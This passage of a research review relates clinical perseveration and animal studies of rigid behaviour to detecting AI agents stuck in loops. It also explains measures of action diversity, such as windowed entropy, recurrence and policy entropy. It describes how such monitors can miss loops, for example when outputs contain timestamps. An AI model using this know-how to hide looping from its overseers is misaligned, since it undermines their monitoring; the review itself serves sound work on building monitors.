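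The confusion also affects the statistics. Mühlbäck and colleagues cite a large observational study in which 13.2% of patients had moderate to severe compulsions or perseveration, counted together. *An International Survey-based Algorithm for the Pharmacologic Treatment of Obsessive-Compulsive Behaviors* gives a range of 20% to 50%, also under one label for both. One of its suggested interview questions is whether the patient gets stuck on ideas that keep coming back, and a patient with either condition might say yes.

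Individual cases can be just as unclear. *¿Compulsion or perseveration?* (Ruiz Moliner, Pérez Romero and colleagues, 2022) describes a 54-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who had been treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder for 35 years. Her repetitive behaviour had increased until she depended on others for daily tasks. Her severe anxiety suggested compulsion, but her lack of obsessive ideas suggested perseveration. In hospital her movement improved and she began eating again, but the repetition did not change. Her doctors had to consider whether she was developing frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the frontal and temporal lobes.

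Awareness is also a less reliable guide outside Huntington's disease. The patients in *Perseveration happens!* perseverate even though they know which word they want. Virameteekul and Bhidayasiri list the sense of control over one's actions as normal in compulsion but unknown in perseveration.

### When variety itself is the measure

In a few tests, low variety is itself the symptom. Kolb describes one in which patients have five minutes to draw as many different abstract doodles as they can. A healthy volunteer filled the page with varied designs. After several minutes, a patient with frontal lobe damage had made only four drawings, all similar. When the examiner encouraged her to try something else, she drew three stick figures, which broke the rule against drawing recognisable things.

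Variety is a fair measure here because the instructions require it. Most tasks given to an agent, such as fixing a bug, have no such requirement.

Speech is a less artificial case. *Correlating natural language processing and automated speech analysis with clinician assessment* compared computer measurements with clinicians' ratings of how people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease described a picture. Patients rated higher for perseveration used a smaller range of words, repeated more of them from one utterance to the next, and said things less closely related to the picture.

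This is the nearest clinical parallel to measuring an agent's action diversity, and it is somewhat encouraging. But a clinician who hears the same words repeated will naturally rate perseveration higher, so we should expect some correlation with vocabulary. The distance from the picture adds information that a word count can't, because it relates the speech to the task.

A narrow range of choices can also be deliberate. *Executive function in high-functioning autism* examined autistic people who made unusually consistent choices in a gambling task. When the options were framed as losses, those with more repetitive symptoms responded faster. They may have decided in advance what to do and then stuck to it. According to the paper, this probably doesn't fit any of the three kinds of perseveration, but researchers don't understand either behaviour well enough to be certain.

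### Applying the criteria to an agent

Each of these diagnoses starts with repetition but also requires other evidence. The table compares the criteria and what a record of an agent's actions and observations can show about each.

| Criterion | Persistence | Perseveration | Compulsion | In an agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | Changes course once the evidence is strong enough | Continues despite it | May continue, since the aim is to relieve a thought | Visible if the feedback is clear |
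| Current goal | The behaviour serves it | The behaviour has outlasted it or doesn't fit it | The aim is to ease or counter an obsession | Partly visible |
| Ability to stop | Under voluntary control | Impaired | The person feels driven to continue | Shows only whether the agent stopped |
| Awareness | Usually present | Often absent | Usually present | Not visible |
| Distress | Varies | Often slight | Common | Not visible |

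Feedback is the most useful criterion for an agent, and in one respect it is easier to apply than in a clinic, because the log records exactly what the environment returned before each action, whereas a doctor often has to guess what a patient noticed. But the harness may have since removed a result from the agent's prompt, so a monitor also needs to know which results were still there when the agent acted. An agent that has lost the record of a failed call is similar to a patient who never heard the word "incorrect" and so isn't perseverating in the usual sense.

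The feedback also has to show clearly whether a response was wrong. The card test works because "incorrect" is unambiguous and the examiner knows the rule. The repeated server search in CodeGym produced no such feedback.

The user's request is in the log, so the agent's goal is partly visible. Deciding whether a particular action serves that goal takes judgement, as it does with a patient. The agent's written reasoning may help but isn't conclusive. We would also need an experiment to find out whether the agent could have stopped if its situation had been different, because a log can't show this.

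Clinicians separate perseveration from compulsion largely by the patient's awareness and distress, which have no reliable equivalent in an agent's log. An agent can write that it is stuck or frustrated, but nobody has established that such text reflects an inner state the way a patient's answer does. Asking whether a looping agent is compulsive therefore makes little sense. We can still distinguish perseveration from persistence if we judge by how the agent responds to feedback and whether its actions serve its goal.

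Even among people, similar behaviour can have different causes. Damage to different parts of the brain can lead to the same errors on the card test, and healthy students make some of them too. *Inferring What to Do* suggests that the clapping patient continues because seeing, hearing and feeling the claps provides evidence for clapping, which the patient is less able to weigh against the intended outcome. This closely resembles a language model continuing a pattern in its own prompt. But the explanation of the patient's behaviour is a theoretical model, and the evidence about the language model comes from ordinary text generation. Researchers would have to test each explanation directly in patients and in agents to show a common mechanism.

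## What do animal experiments show about narrowed behaviour?

Animal researchers can run tests that doctors mostly can't, such as giving a drug at several doses, switching off particular brain cells, or moving a reward and counting how many tries the animal takes to follow it. In some of these experiments, an animal's behaviour narrows as it becomes more rigid, which is what the narrowing hypothesis predicts for a stuck agent, but in others, the behaviour of healthy animals narrows because they have learned what works.

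### Amphetamine and the shrinking repertoire

The closest precedent for the hypothesis comes from drug research. Lyon and Robbins (1975), in *The action of central nervous system stimulant drugs*, proposed that as the dose of amphetamine rises, an animal responds faster within fewer categories of behaviour. Le Moal, in *Mesocorticolimbic Dopaminergic Neurons*, illustrates this with a drawing that shows fewer activities, each performed faster, at each higher dose.

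It is well established that a rat given a low dose of a stimulant generally runs around, rears up and sniffs, while at a high dose it stays in one place and licks, bites or gnaws over and over, which researchers call stereotypy. According to *The Effects of Locus Coeruleus and Norepinephrine in Methamphetamine Toxicity*, rats given a higher dose switch from running to stereotypy sooner, and the stereotypy lasts longer. *Rats overexpressing the dopamine transporter display behavioral and neurobiological abnormalities* reports that in normal rats, 0.5 mg per kilogram of body weight had no effect, 2 mg increased running, and 5 mg produced repetitive behaviour.

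*Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* cites animal studies in which drugs that act like dopamine made responses more frequent and shorter as the dose increased. This suggests one way that speed could narrow behaviour. An animal that starts actions more often and spends less time on each may no longer finish anything that takes a while, such as exploring a cage, so short acts like licking would take over.

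The theory holds that two dopamine systems compete, one driving movement around the cage and the other driving stereotypy. It also predicts that at some doses their effects should blend, so that the rat still runs but keeps to the same routes. McHale tested this in a 1994 thesis, *Studies into Amphetamine-Induced Unconditioned Behaviour in the Rat*, by analysing images of the routes that rats took across an open floor, and the results supported the theory. Three of the four drugs added to the amphetamine reduced running without making the routes any less stereotyped, so how much a rat moves can change separately from how repetitively it moves.

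The dose at which behaviour narrows varies between animals, even for one drug in one species. At 2 mg, rats bred to have extra dopamine transporter, a protein that clears dopamine away, made repetitive mouth movements, while normal rats were still running. Upbringing matters too. Sahakian, Robbins and colleagues (1975) found in *The effects of psychomotor stimulants on stereotypy and locomotor activity* that rats reared in social deprivation showed more intense stereotypy than other rats at 0.5 and 1.5 mg, although the two groups ran about equally. At 5 mg, stereotypy was at its maximum in both groups.

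### When rigid behaviour looks varied

Some later experiments with the same drug found the opposite. Evenden (2002), in *The effects of psychotomimetics and psychomotor stimulants on two schedules*, gave eight rats a choice of two levers. In each round the computer picked one lever at random, without signalling which, and each press on that lever had about a one in ten chance of ending the round. Presses on the other lever did nothing, so a rat that never switched might never end the round. Half the rounds ended with food and half with only a light. The rat then had to open the food tray to start the next round. If it kept pressing levers instead after a round without food, Evenden counted those presses as perseveration.

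A low dose of amphetamine (0.8 mg) raised the share of presses on which the rats changed levers from 24.5% to 31.5%, and cut perseveration from 17.1% of presses to 8.3%. It also slowed the rats slightly, from 1.46 presses a second to 1.25. Evenden repeated the test at the end of the study and got almost the same result. None of these changes fits a simple reading of the theory, which predicts faster pressing and less switching.

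The dose may have been too low to produce the narrowing the theory predicts. In earlier experiments with doses up to 2.3 mg, rats both switched more and perseverated more, sometimes at the same dose, though perseveration generally required a higher one. These results give the theory some support, but they also show that the drug can increase variety at doses below those that reduce it. The effect also depends on what the animal was doing before the drug. In a second task, amphetamine increased switching most at the points where the rats had rarely switched without it.

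Switching can itself be stereotyped. In *Stereotyped responding on a two-choice guessing task by marmosets and humans* (1988), on amphetamine, marmosets repeated the same choice more often, whereas human volunteers alternated more, which the paper suggests may be a stereotyped form of switching. Someone who guesses left, right, left, right uses both options equally, so a count of the choices would show the greatest possible variety, even though each guess can be predicted from the one before.

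In *A temporal and spatial scaling hypothesis for the behavioral effects of psychostimulants*, Paulus and Geyer found a similar problem in the paths that drugged rats took around a chamber. They calculated one number for the balance of quick and slow movements and another for how crooked the path was. To get the second, they measured the same path with longer and longer rulers. Doubling the ruler's length halves the number of ruler lengths in a straight path, which gives a score of 1. In a crooked path, the number falls by more than half because the longer ruler cuts off corners, so the score is higher.

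Amphetamine raised the number for quick movements from 1.15 without the drug to 1.95 at 2 mg, but the score for crookedness stayed at about 1.5, so the rats sped up without much change in the shape of their paths. Across all the drugs in the study, stereotyped behaviour appeared at both ends of the crookedness scale, which Paulus and Geyer interpreted as two kinds of perseveration. A rat that repeatedly runs the length of the box would score low, and a rat that fidgets in a corner would score high, so a detector that looked only for low scores would miss the fidgeting rat.

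Methamphetamine can make an animal both switch too often and stay too long within one session. *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating* reanalysed data from rats that chose among three ports, which gave sugar 70%, 30% and 10% of the time. Once a rat had settled on the best port, the best and worst ports swapped rates. Compared with rats given salt water, rats that had been on methamphetamine for weeks more often left a port that had just given sugar, and stayed too long with a port that hadn't. Over a whole session, the extra switching and staying could partly cancel out and leave an overall measure of variety looking fairly normal, so detecting the fault requires comparing each choice with the result just before it.

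Scopolamine, another drug in Evenden's lever task, gives the clearest case of variety without flexibility. At the highest dose the rats switched levers on 35.0% of presses, up from 17.1%. Evenden also calculated how much their choice of lever depended on whether the last round had ended in food. This index fell from 0.42 to about zero, so the rats were choosing as if the result made no difference. The decline across doses was statistically significant, though no single dose had a significant effect on its own. The rats had also nearly stopped pressing, with their rate falling from 1.68 presses a second to 0.17. Judged by action diversity alone, they would have looked better than undrugged rats, even though they had largely disengaged from the task.

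### Reversal learning

Reversal learning tests flexibility more directly. An animal learns that only one of two options gives a reward, and then the experimenter switches which one does. This is simpler than the card sorting test in the previous section because the animal only has to reverse its choice, without shifting its attention to a different feature.

Researchers usually divide the errors after the swap into two phases. They count errors as perseveration while the animal still mostly picks the old option, and as trouble with learning once it has begun to try the new one. In some maze studies the first phase ends with the first correct choice, and in others when the animal makes three correct choices in a block of four.

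Marmosets on amphetamine did very badly on this test. *Perseverative Behaviour after Amphetamine; Dissociation of Response Tendency from Reward Association* reports that they made almost all of their extra errors at the start of the reversal. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the animals still expected a reward from the old object or couldn't break the habit of reaching for it.

A rat may also persist with an old choice because it is avoiding the alternative, a possibility central to *The rat's not for turning*, a review by Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues (2015). Suppose a rat has learned to dig for food in a bowl that smells of mint and to ignore one that smells of lemon. When the food is moved to the lemon bowl, the rat keeps digging in the mint bowl. It may still be drawn to mint because mint used to mean food, which the review calls perseverance. Or it may be avoiding lemon because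 the lemon bowl never held food before, which the review calls learned non-reward. The rat makes the same error in both cases, and since both bowls are present on every trial, dividing the errors into early and late doesn't separate the two explanations.

Replacing one of the bowls separates perseverance from learned non-reward. To test for perseverance, the experimenter offers the mint bowl, now empty, alongside a bowl that has a new smell and contains food. A rat that keeps choosing mint can't be doing it to avoid lemon. To test for learned non-reward, the experimenter offers the lemon bowl, now containing food, alongside an empty bowl with a new smell. If the rat still avoids lemon, it isn't because it is drawn back to mint.

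Treatments that all affect ordinary reversal learning give surprisingly different results on these tests. Several of these treatments involve the orbitofrontal cortex, a region on the underside of the frontal lobe, or serotonin, a chemical messenger that acts there and elsewhere in the brain.

| Treatment | Ordinary reversal | Leaving the option that used to pay | Taking up the option that never paid |
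|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex (rats) | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Loss of serotonin in the orbitofrontal cortex (marmosets) | Worse | Worse | Normal |
| Blocking one type of serotonin receptor (mice) | Better | Normal | Better |

The rats with orbitofrontal damage were slow to reverse, and an observer would probably have called them perseverative, yet they gave up the old option more easily than healthy rats did. Their difficulty was in trying the option they had previously rejected. The results were similar in a different experiment that temporarily shut down the same region. Those rats took the normal time to stop responding to the old signal but were slow to start responding to the new one. The marmosets that had lost serotonin had the opposite problem and were stuck on the old option, as the word "perseveration" suggests.

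New smells complicate the two tests because an animal may like or dislike novelty. Nilsson and colleagues point out that this preference should affect the tests in opposite ways. An animal attracted to new things will do well when the new bowl has the food and badly when it doesn't. Rats with orbitofrontal damage showed the same pattern, so a liking for novelty might explain some of their result. But it alone wouldn't explain why they also did worse on ordinary reversal, where nothing is new.

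To avoid the problem, some of the same researchers designed a version for rats with a third, familiar option that is rewarded half the time, both before and after the swap. Eight trials in every ten offer the usual pair. The other two pair the third option with each of the usual ones, so the experimenters can measure attraction and avoidance in the same animal. Both affected the rats' choices, and the strength of each effect seemed to vary from rat to rat.

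An AI agent could make the same error for either reason. Suppose it keeps editing a file unrelated to the bug. Its early edits there may have fixed something, or it may have searched the right file once, found nothing, and ruled it out. In the second case, telling it to stop editing the wrong file might not help, because it would still have no reason to return to the right one. The log would show the same run of edits in both cases, but the results of earlier searches would help distinguish them.

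### Healthy animals also narrow

A narrow range of behaviour is often the result of successful learning. In *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025) trained hungry mice in a T-shaped maze with food in only one arm. The mice practised until they chose that arm on more than 90% of trials in two consecutive sessions, which took about seven sessions on average. Shannon entropy, the measure of variety introduced in the first section, is 1 bit for a mouse that uses both arms equally and about 0.47 bits for one that goes to the same arm 90% of the time. Training cut the variety of the mice's choices by half or more, and they found food more often as a result.

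When the researchers moved the food to the other arm, untreated mice explored that arm and eventually learned to go there. The variety in their choices would therefore have risen for a while, then fallen again once they relearned the task. This exploration is useful because a mouse that never tried the other arm could not find out that the food had moved.

Animals' behaviour can narrow even when there is no reward to learn about. *Hippocampal serotonin depletion unmasks differences in the hyperlocomotor effects* measured the entropy of rats' paths around a test chamber. In rats injected only with salt water, entropy declined over the session as they got used to the chamber and repeated their routes more. Some of these rats had earlier had serotonin removed from part of the brain, but this hadn't changed their entropy at the start. The drug phencyclidine (PCP) kept entropy high throughout.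 A monitor that treated falling entropy as a warning would therefore have flagged the undrugged rats but not the drugged ones.

*Beyond Single Discrete Responses* found that rats spread themselves more widely around a chamber when water rewards arrived at fixed intervals than when the intervals varied. One plausible reason is that a rat that can predict the next delivery has time to wander off in between.

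Animals can also learn to vary their behaviour because it is rewarded. In Evenden's second task, a rat got food for changing levers, but only after it had made 21 presses in any order. Trained rats mostly repeated the same lever at the start of each count and switched more and more often towards the end. This change came entirely from how the task gave rewards. A monitor that saw only a few presses would have classed the same rat as rigid or flexible, depending on whether they came from the start or the end of the count.

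Nilsson and colleagues describe the overtraining reversal effect, in which extra practice on the original choice can make an animal switch faster when the reward moves to the other option. This may be because practice makes the animal attend more closely to the feature that distinguishes the options, which still matters after the reward moves. Animals that go through several reversals also tend to learn the later ones faster. In both cases, how narrow the animal's behaviour looked before the reversal would be a poor guide to how well it would adapt.

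Even behaviour that researchers score as perseveration may do little harm. *Differences in the performance of NK1R−/− (‘knockout’) and wildtype mice* (Porter, Pillidge and colleagues, 2016) compared 12 mice that lacked a receptor for one of the brain's chemical messengers with 12 normal ones. The mice had to respond to some lights and ignore others. Those without the receptor perseverated more throughout training and testing, which made them about a tenth of a second slower to collect their milk reward. But they were just as accurate as the normal mice and completed more trials in the final test, an average of 213 against 179.

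### Persist, explore or give up

Ahmadlou and colleagues then looked for brain cells that control these changes. They studied the median raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem with three main types of cell. About 60% of its cells release GABA, which quietens other cells, about 25% release glutamate, which excites them, and 5% to 10% release serotonin. The researchers altered the cells so that light from an implanted fibre could switch one type on or off while the mouse moved around.

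In the main test, a mouse had two minutes in a box with 20 small objects it hadn't seen before. The researchers labelled its actions from video and used a statistical model to sort the sequence into three states. In the perseverative state, the mouse spent a long time biting, holding or carrying one or a few objects. In the exploratory state, it moved quickly from one object to the next, and in the disengaged state, it sat or walked around without touching any. Untreated mice spent about equal time in each state.

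Switching off the GABA cells made mice spend most of the test in the perseverative state and almost no time in the other two. Suppressing the cells for two seconds was enough to keep a mouse at an object. The maze test showed perseveration in the usual sense. After the food had moved, mice with these cells switched off kept choosing the old arm more than untreated mice did.

Switching on the glutamate cells made mice explore, which made their behaviour more varied but less useful in the tasks tested. They spent more time moving between objects, and in the maze they more often entered the arm without food. In another task, where a mouse had to poke its nose into one port to earn water, they went to poke ports that did nothing.

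Switching off the serotonin cells made mice disengage. They left the objects alone and completed fewer trials for water rewards. Switching the same cells on had no effect, and neither did switching off the glutamate cells, so neither cell type controlled behaviour in both directions. Many of the comparisons used only about five mice per group.

"Perseverative" has a broader meaning in this study than in clinical use. It includes a mouse chewing one interesting object for two minutes when it has no evidence that it should stop. In another task, mice chose among three options whose chances of giving water changed over time. With the GABA cells off, they strongly preferred whichever option was most likely to give water and stopped trying the others, which works well until the odds change. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's own account of the study, *Should I stay or should I go?* (2025), mostly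 uses "perseverance", which fits these results better.

So the same change in the brain produced efficient behaviour in one task and a failure to adapt in another. Ahmadlou and colleagues think this is because suppressing the cells makes whatever the animal is currently doing feel strongly positive. Mice repeatedly returned to a port that switched the cells off, and even picked up and bit objects coated in a chemical from fox urine, which untreated mice never did. If this is right, the mice may have noticed that the food had moved but still found the old arm attractive enough to keep choosing it.

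Persistence is not a defect in itself. Gutierrez-Castellanos, Sarra and colleagues (2024), in *Maturation of cortical input to dorsal raphe nucleus increases behavioral persistence*, link greater persistence in mice to the normal development of a connection from the cortex to the dorsal raphe nucleus, a part of the brainstem.

Disengagement is a further complication, because a mouse that sits in a corner also does very few different things. Lyon and Robbins's theory would at least distinguish it from a rat on a high dose of amphetamine, which does few things very fast. Giving up can also be sensible. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* (Priestley, Chiew and colleagues, 2025) found that monkeys moved from a high-motivation state to a low-motivation one when rewards became scarce. In the security tests described earlier, one model often quit when it was failing,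 and the other mostly kept going until its allowance ran out. Either could show low diversity, but the model that kept going would need prompting to try something else, while the one that quit might need a reason to continue.

### Changing what pays

The maze experiment shows how to separate skill from perseveration. Before the food moves, a skilled mouse and a perseverating one both go to the same arm nearly every time, so their choices don't distinguish them. After the food moves, the skilled mouse starts to try the other arm and the perseverating one mostly doesn't. Once the skilled mouse has relearned the task, it goes to one arm again, and its variety is as low as it was at the start. Low variety therefore means different things before and after the move, and interpreting it requires a record of where the food is.

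Researchers could run the same test on an AI agent. They could let it settle into a routine that works, change the environment so that only a different action works, and count how many more times the agent tries the old routine. A few repeats wouldn't necessarily mean the agent is stuck, since healthy mice also return to the old arm for a while, and a single failure is weak evidence of a change when rewards come only some of the time. Adding a third option, as in the rat experiments, would help show whether an agent that fails to switch is persisting with its old action or avoiding the right one.

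A monitor watching real work can't move the food as an experimenter can, but the environment sometimes changes on its own. A command that used to work starts to return an error, or a search that kept finding new files begins to return ones the agent has already read. If the results make it clear that the old action no longer helps, the agent's next few steps are better evidence of whether it is stuck than the variety of its actions before the change.

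## How is the diversity of an agent's actions measured?

To detect narrowing, a monitor has to measure how varied the actions in part of an agent's log are. Counting how often the agent takes each action is easy, but the result depends heavily on which calls the monitor treats as the same action, how far back it counts and what it compares the count with. These choices can make a stuck agent look varied or a working one look stuck.

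### Entropy over recent actions

The usual measure is Shannon entropy over a sliding window, meaning the agent's last N calls. If action i makes up a share pᵢ of those calls, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Suppose an agent's last 12 calls were six file reads, three searches and three edits. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and each type contributes half a bit, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. Twelve reads would give 0 bits, and four calls of each type would give 1.58 bits, the maximum for three types. After the next call, the window drops the oldest call and the monitor recalculates the entropy. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give the entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

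In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) calculate the entropy of tool names over a window of five calls. They raise an alarm when entropy rises, because they want to detect agents that have become disorganised. Their description of this collapse includes loops over the same tool calls, but loops normally lower entropy, so the alarm would tend to miss them. The measure is also coarse, because five calls can produce only seven different entropy values.

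An agent with more actions to choose from can have higher entropy, so comparing agents with different numbers of tools requires normalising it. Dividing H by log₂ K, the maximum entropy for K actions, gives a number between 0 and 1, but papers can define K differently. In the example above, 1.5 bits becomes 0.95 if K is the number of different actions the agent used (3), 0.50 if K is the number of available tools (8), and 0.42 if K is the number of calls in the window (12).

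The share of distinct actions is even simpler. In the same example, it is 3/12, or 0.25. It would also be 0.25 for ten reads, one search and one edit, although the entropy of that window is only 0.82 bits. A monitor that uses this share alone would miss an agent that mostly repeats one action but occasionally tries others.

### The U-value in animal research

Researchers who study variety in animal behaviour often use normalised entropy too, under the name U-value:

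U = −Σ αᵢ log αᵢ / log β

Here αᵢ is the share of responses in category i, and β is the number of categories available. In a typical experiment, a pigeon pecks two keys four times and earns a reward if the sequence differs from its recent ones. Each four-peck sequence counts as one response, so β is 16. U is 0 if the pigeon always produces the same sequence and 1 if it uses all 16 equally.

*An Analysis of U-Value as a Measure of Variability* (Kong and colleagues, 2017) tested the measure on made-up data. One set of 100 responses cycled through four options in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. Another used the first option 25 times, then the second 25 times, and so on. Both sets scored 1.0, the maximum, while responses chosen at random scored 0.98, so the measure rated two fixed patterns as slightly more variable than random choice.

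The same value can also describe different behaviour. When 16 options are available, an animal that uses eight of them equally often scores about 0.75, and so can one that uses all 16 unevenly. Adding options that the animal never uses lowers the score, even if its behaviour doesn't change. Kong and colleagues recommend also reporting how many options the animal used and a measure that depends on the order of responses.

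This matters for agents because they often have more options than there are actions in a short window. If an agent has 40 tools, its U-value over 12 calls cannot exceed 0.67, even if every call uses a different tool. Giving an agent more tools could therefore lower its U-value and look like narrowing.

In *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, Nergaard and Holth (2020) object to relying on totals taken after behaviour has settled, because these can leave out how the behaviour developed. Taking totals over a sliding window partly avoids this problem but still discards the order of calls within each window.

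### What counts as the same action

Four windows of 12 calls each show how much the definition of an action affects entropy:

- **Repeated test:** the agent runs the same failing test every time and gets the same output.
- **Edit–test loop:** the agent alternates between writing the same text to a file and running the same test, with the same results.
- **Six edits:** the agent makes six different edits and runs the same test after each one, with a different result from every call.
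- **Build polling:** the agent repeatedly checks a build that is still running, and the reported progress changes each time.

| Window | Tool name only | Tool name and arguments | Tool name, arguments and observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated test | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Edit–test loop | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Six edits | 1 bit | 2.29 bits | 3.58 bits |
| Build polling | 0 bits | 0 bits | 3.58 bits |

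If calls are compared only by tool name, the agent making six different edits looks the same as the one repeating a single edit, and waiting for a build looks the same as rerunning a failed test. Adding the arguments separates the two editing agents. For the agent making different edits, the test still makes up half the calls, but each edit now has a share of 1/12, so the entropy is 0.5 + 6 × (1/12) × log₂ 12, or 2.29 bits. Only the observations distinguish waiting for a build from rerunning a failed test. When all 12 calls count as different, the entropy is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, the maximum for 12 calls.

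Including observations can hide a loop if they contain irrelevant differences. Suppose the failing test prints the current time. All 12 outputs are then different, so the repeated test also scores 3.58 bits and the monitor misses the loop. Durations, process numbers and temporary file names can have the same effect.

The monitor could remove such details before comparing outputs, but it needs a rule for which ones are irrelevant. Deleting every number would make the repeated test detectable again, but it would also hide the build's progress from 41% to 42% and make the polling agent look stuck. Deleting only text in a known time format is safer, though someone may have to write such rules for each tool.

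Arguments need similar cleaning. Chen and colleagues put each call into a standard form before comparing it, so that differences in formatting don't hide a repeat. *AgentLoop* (2026), a system for controlling agents while they run, groups calls by tool and sorts their arguments before comparing them. Without sorting, two identical searches could count as different because they list the folder and the search term in a different order.

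In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) use fixed rules to give each of a coding agent's calls a coarser label for its purpose and result, such as "edit with syntax error" or "test run with failure". A timestamp doesn't change these labels, so the repeated test would still score 0. But an agent that fixes one of ten failing tests with each edit would look much like one whose edits do nothing, because the test run still ends in failure.

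Action labels can be too coarse. Cho and colleagues compared their usual labels with a version that recorded only who sent each message, such as the user or the agent. On most of their datasets, they predicted failure about equally well with either version. The difference was largest where the simpler version left three or fewer distinct labels, and so no longer showed which tool the agent had used.

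Entropy also treats all differences between actions as equal. *Behavioral variability, elimination of responses, and delay-of-reinforcement gradients*, a study of rats poking their noses into holes, notes that its entropy measure ignores how far apart the holes are. For an agent, correcting one letter in a search term counts as much as switching from searching to running the program.

### Measures that depend on order

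Transition entropy measures how predictable the next action is once the previous one is known:

H(next | previous) = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ p(j | i) log₂ p(j | i)

Here p(j | i) is the share of transitions from action i that lead to action j, and pᵢ is now the share of all transitions that start from i. In the edit–test loop, edits and tests always alternate, so transition entropy is 0. It is also 0 for the 1, 2, 3, 4 cycle that gets a perfect U-value. For a long sequence of random choices among four options, it is close to 2 bits.

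Working agents also follow routines, so low transition entropy does not necessarily indicate a problem. Across 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, Cho and colleagues measured an entropy of 2.16 bits when they ignored previous actions and 1.06 bits when they accounted for the previous one. Accounting for the previous two lowered the figure to 0.80 bits, and adding a third made almost no further difference.

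Recurrence measures compare every pair of calls in the window. The recurrence rate is the share of pairs that match. Determinism is the share of those matching pairs that are part of a repeated sequence of calls. The table shows both measures for the four windows. There, two calls match if they have the same tool name and arguments, even if their observations differ, and a repeated sequence must be at least two calls long.

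| Window | Share of distinct actions | Transition entropy | Recurrence rate | Determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated test | 0.08 | 0 bits | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Edit–test loop | 0.17 | 0 bits | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Six edits | 0.58 | 1.06 bits | 0.23 | 0 |
| Build polling | 0.08 | 0 bits | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Determinism distinguishes the two editing agents most clearly. Both keep rerunning the same test, but only the looping agent also repeats the same edit. None of these measures distinguishes polling from the repeated test, because the difference is in what the agent observes.

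But adding the observations can make transition entropy misleading. If every call in the window is different, each is followed by only one other call, so the formula gives 0 bits, the same as for a perfect loop, even if the agent's behaviour is unpredictable. The measure is therefore useful only when actions recur often enough to show what tends to follow them, which is hard to achieve with 12 calls.

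Some methods detect repeated sequences directly. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model had to open a mechanical puzzle by choosing which joint to move. The paper counts a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions appears twice in an attempt. That rule would catch the edit–test loop, but if it compared only tool names, it would also flag the agent making six different edits.

Compression is a more general way to find repeated patterns. A program such as gzip replaces text that has already appeared with a short reference to the earlier copy, so a repetitive log shrinks more than a varied one. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) measures how much ordinary text shrinks by dividing the compressed size by the original size. The method suits whole runs better than short windows because gzip adds at least 18 bytes to every file, so a record of 12 one-letter actions would grow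 when compressed.

Yang and colleagues compared two other ways to find repeated patterns in the logs of coding agents. The first, Sequitur, replaces each repeated pair of symbols with a new symbol, then looks for repeated pairs among the new symbols too. This lets it find loops within loops, but only when the repetition is exact. The second, Matrix Profile, represents each step as a list of numbers for features such as the tool, its arguments, the length of the output and whether there was an error. It then finds the earlier stretch of the run that is most similar to the current one, so it can detect approximate repetition.

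On the same 30 runs by one model, Sequitur found three loops using tool names and one using the purpose-and-result labels, while Matrix Profile found 36. The methods detect different things, so a loop rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers detected the loops. This comparison doesn't show which count is closest to the truth.

### Policy entropy

All the measures so far describe behavioural entropy. Policy entropy comes from the model's own probabilities and has a value at every step, so it doesn't need a window.

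In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) calculate policy entropy for a customer service agent that can call one of 16 tools or reply to the user. They take the probability that the model will start a tool call and divide it among the tools according to the probability of each tool's name. They assign the remaining probability to replying. They then apply the same entropy formula to these 17 probabilities, which gives a policy entropy of at most ln 17, or 2.83 nats.

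This differs from averaging the model's uncertainty over all the text it writes. Xu and colleagues point out that such an average mixes uncertainty about the choice of action with uncertainty about other things. A model may be unsure how to word its reasoning and almost certain about the punctuation in a tool call, but neither helps much in predicting which tool it will choose. However, their version counts only tool names, so it misses uncertainty about the arguments.

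In tests with Qwen3-8B, the median policy entropy before any faults were introduced was about 0.005 nats, which means the model typically assigned more than 99.9% of the probability to one action. Entropy this low has almost no room to fall. However, the runs followed the benchmark's own solution until then, and an agent that had chosen its own path might have been less certain.

In the edit–test loop, policy entropy may be close to 0 even though behavioural entropy is 1 bit. Transition entropy would be closer to policy entropy here because both are conditioned on the agent's last action, though policy entropy is also conditioned on the rest of the prompt.

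A fall in policy entropy is no easier to interpret than a fall in behavioural entropy. Xu and colleagues note that lower policy entropy could mean the agent has settled on a wrong answer or is confidently retrying a failed call, which may be the right thing to do. They therefore also record which action has become more likely.

Not every company that sells access to a model provides these probabilities, but a monitor may not lose much without them. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) removed the data on the model's uncertainty from a monitor that also used the agent's actions and text, and the monitor ranked runs just as well.

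### Why short windows give low readings

Entropy calculated from a small sample is too low on average. If an agent uses eight actions equally often over a long run, a window of 12 calls will usually miss some of them and contain too many of others, so the agent's actions look less varied than they are.

*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of this error. For independent choices, the share of action k in a window varies around its true value pₖ with variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/N. The entropy formula curves downwards, so these variations lower the average result, by about half the variance divided by pₖ. That comes to (1 − pₖ)/(2N) for each action. Since the shares add up to 1, the total over K actions is

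(K − 1) / (2N) nats

The Miller–Madow correction adds this amount back. With eight actions, it is 7/24 nats (0.42 bits) for 12 calls but only 0.05 bits for 100 calls.

In practice the true number of actions may be unknown, so the correction uses the number that appeared in the window. If only five of the eight appear, it adds 0.24 bits instead of 0.42, and the corrected estimate is still too low.

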